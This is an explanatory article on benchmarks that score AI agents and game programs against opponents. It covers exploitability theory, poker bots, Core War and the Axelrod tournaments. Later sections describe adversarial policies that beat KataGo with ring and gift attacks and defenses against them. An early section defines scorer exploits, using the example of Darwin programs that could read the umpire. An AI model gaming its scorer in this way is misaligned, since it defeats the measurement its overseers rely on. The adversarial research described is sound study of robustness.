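# Benchmarks that score AI agents against adversarial programs

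## What it means to score a program against opponents

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring method that researchers use to compare AI systems. Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps. An agent is usually a language model with a terminal in which it writes and edits code. Most benchmarks score the finished code by running tests on it. Some instead run it against other programs that try to beat, break or outbid it, so the code loses points for a weakness whenever an opponent can exploit it.

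SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark that relies on tests. As OpenAI explains in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, each task starts from an already resolved problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and submits a patch. The scorer then runs tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, along with tests that passed both before and after. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the benchmark score in *UTBoost* as the percentage of patches that pass both groups of tests.

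The result for a given patch doesn't depend on what anyone else does, so scores are easy to repeat and compare. But the quality of the tests depends on the people who wrote them, and the tests never improve. Yu and colleagues found that hand-written tests often pass patches that leave the original problem unsolved. Tests can also be too strict. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up selection of the tasks, partly because of such tests. It had audited the 27.6% of tasks that models kept failing and found that at least 59.4% of those, or roughly one task in six across the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. The other reason was contamination, since models had been trained on the tasks and their solutions.

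With opponents, the number depends on something else. Write u(x, y) for the points that program x earns in a match against program y. If the opponents are y₁ to yₙ and the score is a plain average, then

score(x) = [u(x, y₁) + u(x, y₂) + … + u(x, yₙ)] / n

and this changes whenever somebody adds, removes or rewrites an opponent, even if x stays the same to the last character.

Minn, Sun and colleagues (2026) favor scoring agents against opponents because the difficulty can rise as the agents get better. In their benchmark, described in *SWE-Duel*, one coding agent hides a bug and another has to repair it. They have some early evidence that the difficulty does rise. Within one family of models, bugs from the newest version defeated a fixed opponent 42.9% of the time, against 4.0% for older versions. But a score means little unless the reader knows who the opponents were, because a 90% win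 rate against weak programs is easy to get.

### Darwin, Core War and the prisoner's dilemma

Programmers set programs against each other long before language models existed. In August 1961 Victor Vyssotsky of Bell Laboratories proposed a game between programs, and Douglas McIlroy wrote the software to run it that same night. Bell Laboratories' *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971) records the rules. The players' programs shared a section of an IBM 7090's memory, called the arena, where they copied themselves into free space and destroyed other players' copies. An umpire program tracked which parts of the arena each player occupied. Players could protect up to 20 cells of their code, and a program that probed a protected cell lost control of the machine to the program it had probed. Within a couple of weeks Robert Morris had written a 44-cell program that ended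 the game. It adapted to its opponents' patterns of protection by probing a small distance into an enemy's code, then reusing that distance if the attack worked and changing it if the attack failed.

In Core War, which A. K. Dewdney introduced in *Scientific American* in May 1984, programs fight each other inside a simulated computer. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes the rules. The memory is a ring of cells, typically 8,000, each holding one instruction in a small language called Redcode. The simulator loads the programs at random places and executes one instruction from each in turn. It does not distinguish code from data, so a program can overwrite any cell, including the one its opponent is about to execute. The instruction DAT is pure data, and a process that reaches one dies. A program is eliminated when its last process dies.

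The classic small program is Dwarf, which the *Core War Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* prints in full. One of its four cells holds a DAT with a number in it. The other three form a loop that adds 4 to the number, copies the DAT to the cell that many places away, and returns to the start. These copies are bombs, and they land on every fourth cell. Since the core's size, 8,000 cells, is a multiple of four, the bombing eventually reaches Dwarf's own DAT, which it harmlessly replaces with an identical copy, and never hits the loop. A full circuit takes 2,000 bombs, or 6,000 instructions. By then, Dwarf has bombed any other program of four or more cells that hasn't moved.

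A program can counter this by making more copies of itself than Dwarf can hit in time, or by scanning memory for occupied cells and bombing only those. In Coding Horror's *Core War*, the programmer Jeff Atwood likens the copiers to paper, the bombers to rock and the scanners to scissors. *Programming Games*, a catalogue on a Core War site, lists dozens of other games that use the same idea, many of them about robots in an arena, such as RobotWar from the 1970s and CROBOTS from 1985.

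Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, used the same method to study cooperation. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes a tournament in which entrants, mostly game theorists, submitted programs to play a simple game repeatedly. On each move, both players choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Anatol Rapoport's program, Tit for Tat, won among 14 entries by cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. It also won a second tournament with 63 entries.

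That double victory made Tit for Tat famous, but it depended a good deal on which programs Tit for Tat played. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code to compile again and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. When they added 209 other strategies, making a field of 272, Borufsen's program did best of the original entries, in 16th place. Knight and colleagues point out that people entering the second tournament already knew what had won the first, and many wrote programs that resembled Tit for Tat or cooperated well with it. Tit for Tat's win against the original field was not a fluke, though, since it still came first in 61% to 85% of the possible combinations when one to four of the new strategies were added.

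### The parts of a match

King of the Hill, an email contest for Core War players that began at Intel in 1991, already had every part of a modern adversarial benchmark. The *Core War Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes how it worked in the mid-1990s.

A player mailed in a Redcode program. This was the submitted program, or bot, which plays without further help from its author. The server matched it against the opponent pool, the 20 programs then on the "hill". A simulator called pMARS was the match engine, the software that runs the programs against one another and enforces the rules. It ran 100 battles against each opponent.

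The scoring rule also determines what sort of program is worth writing. On the hill, a win earned 3 points and a tie earned 1. Over 100 battles, a program that ties every time gets 100 points, while one that wins half and loses half gets 150, so the rule favors programs that take risks. In another version, all the programs fought at once, and each survivor got (W² − 1)/S points, where W is the number of programs at the start and S the number left. With ten programs, a sole survivor earned 99 points. If all ten survived, they earned 9.9 each.

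Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent within a match. It defects only after the other side has, so it can't collect the 5-point payoff more often than the other side does. Axelrod ranked programs by average points, not matches won, and Tit for Tat came first without winning a match.

Usually within an hour or so, the hill emailed the player a report of how the program had done against the current 20. The player could then change the program and try again. An agent can get far more feedback than this. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), language models can draw on gigabytes of match logs when they revise their bots between rounds.

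The last part is the rating. The hill added up the points, ranked all 21 programs and pushed the lowest one off. The server kept old results, so the programs already on the hill did not replay each other. The scorer is everything that turns a run into a number, including the match engine, its result files and any tests or judges.

### What the adversary is doing

In the games so far, the adversary is a rival player with the same moves and rules as the submitted program, as when one poker bot plays another.

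An attacker, by contrast, looks for an input that makes the submitted program fail. If an agent submits a function that sorts a list of names, the attacker might try an empty list, then a list with the same name twice, then a name with an accent in it. A single wrong answer is enough. A fixed test suite does much the same thing, except that its authors chose the inputs before the function existed. Minn and colleagues describe a benchmark called SwingArena in which one language model writes a patch for a reported problem and another acts as the attacker by writing tests for the patch.

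The adversary can also compete for something that both programs need. For example, two programs might each set a price for the same umbrella, which costs $6 to make, with 100 customers who all buy from the cheaper seller. A program that charges $10 makes $400 if it is the only seller, but nothing if the other program charges $9. The second program takes the first one's customers without attacking it or finding a mistake in its code. An older example is Tierra, an artificial-life system that Kumar and colleagues discuss, where self-copying programs competed for processor time. Yang and colleagues include acquiring resources and maximizing profit among the possible objectives of a contest between programs.

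One game can mix these roles. Darwin's programs were rivals that killed each other, and they were also short of space.

### What an exploit can target

An exploit is a gain that comes from a flaw, and it makes a great difference where the flaw is.

It can be in the opponent's strategy. Take a program for Axelrod's game that always cooperates. Anyone who notices can defect on every move and collect 5 points a time instead of 3, which over a match of 151 moves comes to 755 points instead of 453. The losing program has no bug. It does exactly what its author intended, and the intention was poor. (How much a strategy can lose to the opponent best suited to beat it, relative to the value of the game, is its exploitability.)

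It can also be in the opponent's implementation, where the code fails to do what the author meant. Usually the program crashes or times out. Under Darwin's rules, a player whose program got stuck in a loop lost the game, and in CodeClash an invalid submission loses the round. Danny Champion's program, which came second in Axelrod's second tournament, had a subtler bug. It was meant to start retaliating against opponents that had cooperated less than 60% of the time, but Knight and colleagues discovered that the code never reset its count of the opponent's cooperative moves. If an old count carried over into a new match, the opponent would look more cooperative than it was and could defect after move 25 with little risk of retaliation. They couldn't tell whether this had affected the original results. With the bug fixed, the program came 12th.

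Strategy and implementation aren't always easy to separate. In Core War, the goal is to make the other program crash, but when a poker bot wins because its opponent timed out, the win doesn't show how well it plays poker. Designers have to decide which failures count. In both cases, a program gains from a weakness in another program while staying within the rules, which is called an opponent exploit.

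A scorer exploit is a gain in score made through a flaw in the scorer, without the performance the score is meant to measure. Such exploits have been possible since the first of these games. Darwin's rules forbade programs to look inside the umpire, but the programs ran directly on the machine, so nothing stopped them. Running them through an interpreter would have enforced the rules but, by the inventors' estimate, made the game 20 or 30 times slower. The inventors relied on an honesty rule instead, and all the players were given every program to read at the end of each round. Bell Laboratories' letter describes this as "just as satisfactory", and it probably was among a few colleagues with programs of a few dozen instructions. Reading every program after each round would be much harder in CodeClash, which ran 25,200 rounds.

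## What counts as a good solution when opponents respond

With a fixed test suite, the best program is the one that passes the most tests. The meaning of "best" is less obvious when programs face opponents, because a program can do very well against its test opponents and still be easy for others to beat. Game theory offers several definitions, all of which use u(x, y), the points that program x earns against program y. They also let a program choose its moves at random with set probabilities.

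The most direct definition is the highest average payoff against a given opponent pool. If w(y) is the share of the pool made up of program y, the best program is the x that maximizes

Σ w(y) · u(x, y), summed over every y in the pool.

Game theorists call this x the best response to the pool. Likewise, the best response to a single opponent y is the x that maximizes u(x, y).

A more cautious definition is the best worst-case payoff. It judges x by its result against the strategy that hurts it most, whether or not anyone has submitted that strategy. The best program is then the one that achieves

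max over x of [ min over y of u(x, y) ].

Then there is equilibrium play. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. For two players with payoffs u₁ and u₂, it is a pair (x\*, y\*) such that

u₁(x\*, y\*) ≥ u₁(x, y\*) for every x, and u₂(x\*, y\*) ≥ u₂(x\*, y) for every y,

so neither player gains by changing alone.

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, equilibrium strategies are exactly the ones with the best worst case. This follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928:

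max over x of [ min over y of u(x, y) ] = min over y of [ max over x of u(x, y) ] = v.

The number v is the value of the game. A player with an equilibrium strategy gets at least v on average, even if the opponent has read its code. For any other strategy, the shortfall in the worst case is its exploitability, which Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, write as

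ex(x) = v − min over y of u(x, y).

In poker and many other games, the two seats aren't equal. *Student of Games* (2021) therefore takes a strategy for each seat, adds up what a best response would earn against each, and halves the total. The value of the game, v, cancels out of that sum, so it doesn't need to be known.

### Rock-paper-scissors with a changing pool

Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The value of the game is 0, since both players have the same moves. Now take a bot that plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Playing paper every round beats the bot half the time and loses a quarter of the time, for an average of 0.25 a round. No other strategy does better, so the bot's exploitability is 0.25. A program that picks uniformly at random has an exploitability of 0, because it wins, loses and ties a third of the time each, whatever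 its opponent does.

For the same reason, random play averages 0 against every opponent. In a pool of 80% always-rock programs and 20% always-scissors programs, always-paper earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 a round. It finishes well ahead of random play even though its exploitability is 1, the worst possible, and random play's is 0. Random play also does poorly in real competitions. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, reran the entries from a rock-paper-scissors programming contest, in which 24 programs tried to predict their opponents and one played at random. The random player came 20th out of 25.

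The pool might not stay the same, though. Replace a share q of it with exploiters, programs that work out how often an opponent plays each move and then give the best response. Against always-paper they play scissors and win every round, so the average payoff of always-paper falls to

0.6(1 − q) − q = 0.6 − 1.6q.

Always-paper's expected score turns negative once q passes 0.375, and random play then does better. Always-paper itself has not changed, and the remaining rock and scissors programs still lose to it as often as before. If a benchmark lets people resubmit, always-paper's success gives them a reason to write programs that exploit it, which is one way rankings end up cycling.

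Even someone who wants equilibrium play may have to choose between equilibria. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) compares two equilibrium strategies for Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards. They tied against an equilibrium opponent, but the more random one did better against all 25 opponents that deviated from equilibrium. In simpler games without hidden cards or a sequence of moves, neither kind of strategy was consistently better. The differences were modest throughout.

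### Limiting the loss with a restricted Nash response

Real programs have the same weakness as always-paper. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling built an approximate best response to each of seven programs for two-player limit Texas hold'em, typically after recording 5 million hands of the program's play. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who folds every hand loses 750. The response to a weak program called A60 beat it by 2,170 but lost to the other six programs by between 305 and 701. The responses to those six programs all lost to A60, although an approximate equilibrium program beat A60 by 93.

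Their compromise, from 2007, is called a restricted Nash response. It needs a model m of how the opponent plays, which might come from an older version of the same program, and a number p between 0 and 1 for how far to trust the model. The solver then looks for an equilibrium of an altered game. As *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) sets it out, this game begins with a weighted coin flip that only the opponent can see. With probability p the opponent has to play m, and otherwise it can play anything. In a zero-sum game, the response is the x that maximizes

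p · u(x, m) + (1 − p) · [ min over y of u(x, y) ].

With p = 1 this is simply the best response to the model, and with p = 0 it is equilibrium play.

The same formula gives the best program for the rock-paper-scissors pool with exploiters in it. The rock and scissors programs are the model, the exploiters are the free opponent, and p = 1 − q. When exploiters make up between 1/6 and 7/12 of the pool, the best program plays rock a third of the time and paper the rest. With fewer exploiters, it always plays paper, and with more, it plays randomly.

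| Program | Payoff against the original pool | Exploitability | Payoff with a share q of exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 − 1.6q |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.47 − 0.8q |
| Uniform random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cruder compromise is to play paper in a third of the rounds and at random in the rest. This also has an exploitability of 1/3, but it scores only 0.2 against the original pool instead of 0.47, partly because it still plays scissors against a pool that mostly plays rock.

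Johanson and colleagues proved that if a restricted Nash response has exploitability ε, no strategy with exploitability ε or less earns more against the model. Suppose another strategy did. The free opponent holds the restricted response down to v − ε and can't hold the other strategy any lower. The other strategy would therefore do better against the model and at least as well against the free opponent. The restricted response then wouldn't be the best reply in the altered game, which by definition it is.

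The theorem limits the expected loss per round but not over a match, so if the model is wrong, the program can keep losing ε in every round. Choosing p doesn't determine ε in advance, so Johanson and colleagues had to try different values of p and measure the resulting exploitability.

They aimed for an exploitability of about 100 in their poker experiment. The restricted response to A60 won 582 from A60, far less than 2,170, but its average over all eight opponents, including the equilibrium program, rose from −142 to 78. The equilibrium program averaged 56. Of the other six restricted responses, three averaged less than the equilibrium program and three beat it by 3 points or fewer.

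Testing against opponents that the designers hadn't used to build the responses gives better evidence for the method. Johanson and colleagues made an adaptive player that switched between four restricted responses according to how well each was doing. It won more against two independently written competition programs than the equilibrium program did. A version that switched between four ordinary best responses did poorly against the same two programs.

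How favorable this trade-off is depends on the opponent. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports a case in Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game, where p = 0.5 kept 46% of a best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. The agent builds its model of the opponent from the hands it has seen. Before it plays a new strategy, it calculates the strategy's exploitability and discards the strategy if that exceeds a set limit. A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's profit but can't push its expected loss per hand above the limit. Simply mixing the full best response with equilibrium play, using the same model and the same p, gave an exploitability 13.6 times the limit. The check has to search the entire game tree, so it only works in fairly small games.

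### Risking only what the opponent has given away

One way to stop a steady loss is to change ε during the match, as McCracken and Bowling's safe policy selection algorithm does. In each round, the program plays whichever strategy looks most profitable among those with an exploitability of at most ε. It then raises or lowers ε by the difference between v and the strategy's expected payoff against the opponent's actual move. It also adds a small allowance to ε that shrinks over time, which in rock-paper-scissors is 1/t in round t.

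The average loss per round approaches zero as the match gets longer. Over 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the allowances add up to about 7.5 points, so the program's expected loss is no more than that. McCracken and Bowling added the algorithm to each of the 24 predicting programs in turn. Fifteen scored significantly higher with it, and none scored significantly lower.

Ganzfried and Sandholm eliminated even the small loss in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015). Over a match of any fixed length, their algorithms guarantee, against any opponent, an expected total no worse than equilibrium play would guarantee. According to Jeary and Turrini, the pair had conjectured in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (2011) that this was impossible.

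The algorithms risk only what the opponent has already given away. Ganzfried and Sandholm call a mistake a "gift" if it lowers the opponent's expected payoff even against an equilibrium strategy. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move averages exactly 0 against the equilibrium strategy of playing at random. So nobody can exploit an always-rock program with complete safety, however many times in a row it has played rock.

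Suppose the game had a fourth move, feather, which loses to the other three. An opponent that plays feather against a program choosing randomly among rock, paper and scissors gives away 1 point. The program adds it to an account, k, which starts at zero and follows the rule

new k = old k + u(x, a) − v,

where x is the strategy that the program used and a is the opponent's move. With k = 1, the program can try always-paper for a round if its model predicts rock, since always-paper can't lose more than 1. If rock does come, k rises to 2. If scissors comes, k drops to 0 and the program returns to equilibrium play. Because u(x, a) is the average over the program's own random choices, a lucky win adds nothing to the account. One of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms risks up to k in every round, while another plays an equilibrium strategy until k is large enough to cover a full best response.

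In poker, the opponent's move reveals only part of its strategy, so the accounting has to be based on the worst case, in which the opponent would have played as damagingly as possible in every situation that didn't come up.

A bigger obstacle is that all these algorithms need an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for the largest poker games. Jeary and Turrini avoid this by replacing v with the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the program starts from. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) also measures safety from the starting strategy, but lets the program fall up to a fixed amount below that strategy's guarantee, and applies the limit even to hands played only to learn about the opponent. These guarantees are easier to get but weaker, because if the starting strategy has a poor worst-case payoff, the program can do just as poorly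 and still count as safe.

### More players and shared interests

*Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that the standard definition of exploitability covers only two-player zero-sum games. In other games, equilibria still exist, but they are much harder to compute, and playing one no longer protects a player whose opponents deviate from it.

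*Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a three-player voting game to show that an equilibrium strategy can lose when opponents play a different equilibrium. Each player picks 0 or 1. If all three agree, they get nothing. Otherwise the two in the majority get 1/2 each and the third loses 1. Everyone playing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone playing 1. A program that plays 0 because it found the first equilibrium loses 1 in every round if the other two have settled on 1. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where players get the same value even if their strategies come from different equilibria.

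Choosing the strategy with the best worst-case payoff doesn't help much. In the voting game, that strategy is to flip a coin, which loses half a point a round on average when both opponents always play 1, even if they haven't conspired. Ge and colleagues prove that in some symmetric games, no strategy can secure an equal share of the payoff (0 in the voting game) against opponents who use fixed but different strategies. The same is true against opponents who all play alike but keep adapting to beat the program. Their algorithms secure an approximately equal share when the opponents all use the same strategy and the program has time to learn it.

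Requiring payoffs to sum to zero in a three-player game does not remove the difficulties of two-player games that aren't zero-sum. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) points out that any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game when a dummy player is added who makes no decisions and pays out whatever the other two win.

The guarantees also lose much of their use even in two-player games if the players' interests partly coincide, as in Axelrod's repeated prisoner's dilemma. Always defecting guarantees at least 1 point a move there, the best worst case of any strategy, and two programs that always defect are in equilibrium. But the worst case assumes an opponent that plays only to lower the program's score, and most opponents in such a game play to raise their own.

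Against Tit for Tat, always defecting earns 5 points on the first move and 1 on each of the other 150, for a total of 155. Always cooperating would earn 453. Tit for Tat's worst case is 150 points, only one fewer than the worst case for always defecting. In a field where every opponent either plays Tit for Tat or always defects, Tit for Tat has the higher average if more than one in 299 opponents plays Tit for Tat.

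Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, adapt the restricted response to two-player games like this one. The player chooses how far to trust a prediction and how much risk to accept if it is wrong. Limiting this risk can still prevent a very low score, but a guarantee of about 1 point a move has little value when cooperation yields 3.

No program for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is best against every opponent. It should open by defecting against a program that always defects, but in a long match it should open by cooperating with a program that cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects forever. A program has to choose its first move before it has seen the opponent move, so its opening can't be best against both.

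A strategy's ranking also depends on the rules of the tournament. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all the settings they tried. An earlier version of the study, Glynatsi and Knight's *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (2020), gives the rankings for each type of tournament. When matches had a fixed length, ten of the top 15 strategies were ones that researchers had trained by computer against the same library of opponents, so their success was not very surprising. When matches could end at random after any move, the top places went mostly to strategies that defect a lot, and always defecting came second. This was largely because of very short matches, and such strategies no longer dominated once the chance of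 ending was below 10% a move. Tit for Tat had its best results in the fixed-length tournaments, where its median finish was about a third of the way down the table.

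## Searching for the opponent that beats a strong program

Researchers can calculate a program's exploitability exactly in small and medium-sized games by searching the whole game tree (*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, 2026). Such a search is infeasible in Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points because players can bet any number of their chips.

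For games this large, researchers stop the program from learning, then train or search for an opponent that beats it. The opponent's average winnings are an estimate of the program's exploitability. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues trained the opponent by trial and error and let it look ahead through possible moves. Their estimates converged to the true exploitability in small games, where they could check the result.

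Apart from sampling luck, such an estimate can be too low but never too high. No opponent y can hold program x below its worst-case payoff, so

v − u(x, y) ≤ ex(x).

A large estimate therefore proves that the program has a serious weakness. A small estimate is harder to interpret, because the program may be hard to beat, or the search may have been too short, used a poor method or had too little access to the program.

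Comparisons between programs are only fair if each one faces a similar search for opponents that can beat it. *NashPG* (2025) gives every trained opponent the same training budget and adds head-to-head matches as a second check. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies one method to successive versions of Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Trained opponents earned about 1 unit a round against an early version but only about 0.25 against later ones. Solly had become harder to exploit, though a better opponent might still earn more than 0.25.

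### Local best response in poker

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, describe local best response (LBR), a search method that takes little compute and needs no training. LBR plays ordinary hands against a frozen bot. It needs unusually good access to the bot, because it has to know how likely the bot would be to take each action with any cards the bot might hold.

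After the deal, LBR holds two cards, and the bot could hold any of the 1,225 two-card hands from the other 50. LBR starts by treating these hands as equally likely. Whenever the bot acts, LBR multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the bot would act that way with it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the bot always raises with two aces but raises only one time in ten with a seven and a two. A raise then multiplies the probability of the aces, relative to that of the seven and two, by ten.

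On its own turn, LBR estimates what each action is worth, counting a fold as 0. It assumes that nobody will bet again, although the bot may fold immediately after a raise. If the pot is P, the cost of calling is c and LBR's chance of having the better hand at the end is w, then a call is worth

w · P − (1 − w) · c.

For a raise of a, LBR adds up the probabilities of the hands that the bot would fold, which gives f. It then recalculates its chance of winning against the remaining hands, w′, which is usually lower than w. The raise is worth

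f · P + (1 − f) · [w′ · (P + a) − (1 − w′) · (c + a)].

Suppose the pot is 100 chips, there is no bet to call, and LBR would win 40% of the time, so checking is worth 40 chips. If a bet of 100 makes the bot fold 70% of its hands, and LBR beats the rest only 20% of the time, the bet is worth 70 + 0.3 × (0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 100) = 58 chips. LBR therefore bets, even though it usually has the worse hand.

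LBR can win much less than the best response because it looks only one action ahead. Lisý and Bowling tested it against a bot that calls every bet. Each player started each hand with 200 big blinds (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). The best response to this bot is to wait until all the cards are out and go all in when ahead, which earns about 50 big blinds a hand. LBR earned 34, because it went all in as soon as its chance of winning passed 50%. When Lisý and Bowling made it check and call through the first two of the four betting rounds, it earned 49. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) still uses LBR with this restriction.

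Lisý and Bowling then tested four bots from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table gives LBR's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand when it could choose from 56 bet sizes.

| Bot | LBR chooses in all four rounds | LBR chooses in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

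A player who folds every hand loses 750. All four bots lost at least four times as much against LBR. Still, Slumbot and Act1 had come second and third in the 2016 competition, where no match among the top three had a margin above 24. Slumbot beat Act1 head to head but lost more to LBR.

Most of the weakness came from grouping similar hands and treating each group as one hand, which the bots' designers had done to make the game small enough to solve. Lisý and Bowling also tested a bot that distinguished every hand but had planned for only a few bet sizes. When LBR kept to those sizes, it lost 536 a hand, although a full best response limited to the same sizes would have won 90. When LBR could use all 56 sizes, it won 2,403 a hand. The first test alone could have made this bot look nearly unbeatable.

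### The attacks on KataGo

The obvious explanation for the poker bots' weakness is that they were solving a simplified game. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays the full game far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat frozen copies of KataGo.

The attackers could make only legal moves. But they could run KataGo's neural network on any position to see which moves it rated highest, and they used this to predict its replies. They couldn't see the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this much access. The attackers started by playing early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as they began to win.

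The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early and then passed too, which ended the game with the attacker ahead under the rules used for computer Go. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without lookahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

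A new attacker, trained against the patched version, won all 1,048 games against it when the patched version played without lookahead. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

KataGo lost less often when it looked further ahead, but it still lost most games to the ring attacker. Researchers measure lookahead in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before a move. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, the attacker beat the unpatched version in 97.3% of games. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting that takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

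Both attackers lose to human amateurs. That rules out the duller explanation that Wang and colleagues had simply trained a better Go program.

People can use the ring attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, learned it from the attacker's game records and, playing without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. Other players have since repeated the attack against KataGo and four other Go programs. The attacking program did much worse against opponents it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

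### Attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defenses. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. In the second, they trained a new program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, because KataGo's developer had suggested that KataGo's network evaluated groups of stones by local patterns and so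 made errors on large rings.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, final attacker from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

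The "gift" attack was new. In it, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, then can't capture one back because of a rule against repeating earlier positions.

The defenses did make attacks harder. FAR.AI's summary, *Beyond the Board*, reports that the ring attacker with a 65% win rate against the December 2023 version won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. The separately trained attacker in the table won 4% at 4,096 visits. But it used less than 5% of the computing power that went into the program it attacked, and the gift attacker used 6%. Tseng and colleagues also treat the computing power an attacker needs as a measure of robustness, which seems sensible, since a win rate alone doesn't show how hard the attacker was to find.

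They also found that defending against any one fixed attack is easy. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. But small changes to the ring, which a human would handle as easily as the original, beat it again.

Later work has looked for ways to find such weaknesses with fewer resources. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for game situations in which a program plays badly, without training an opponent.

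### How exploitable are language models?

Most tests of language models at poker have them play each other. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament for ten models in *Game Arena*, and *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates 28, including GPT-6 Astra. The 2016 bots showed that a program can have a good record against other entrants and still be very exploitable.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) instead had each model play 5,000 hands of no-limit hold'em against a bot that plays close to equilibrium. After adjustment for luck, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting did best, losing 16 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-4 lost 136, and a player who always folded lost 65.

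GPT-5.3's loss comes to 160 on the scale used for LBR. The model's exploitability is at least that high and probably much higher, because the bot doesn't adjust to its opponents and can miss large weaknesses. Equilibrium play in rock-paper-scissors, similarly, only breaks even against a program that always plays rock. Provost and colleagues say the models are "likely highly exploitable". GPT-5.3, for instance, raised an opening bet only when it had one of the very best hands, so an alert opponent would know when to fold.

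Slumbot's results give some idea of how loose the bound could be. It lost 194 a hand to the same near-equilibrium bot in 2022, slightly more than GPT-5.3 did. The 2016 version of Slumbot had lost as much as 4,020 to LBR, about 20 times as much. The ratio for a language model might not be similar, but a loss of 160 to one opponent clearly doesn't rule out a loss in the thousands to another.

Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, looked at individual decisions instead. They had three fairly small models (12 to 14 billion parameters) play five games simple enough to solve. For each decision, they compared the chosen action with the best one available, using an equilibrium strategy to value both. The models did clearly worse than random play in 39 of the 180 combinations of model, memory setting, game and opponent, and clearly better in 100.

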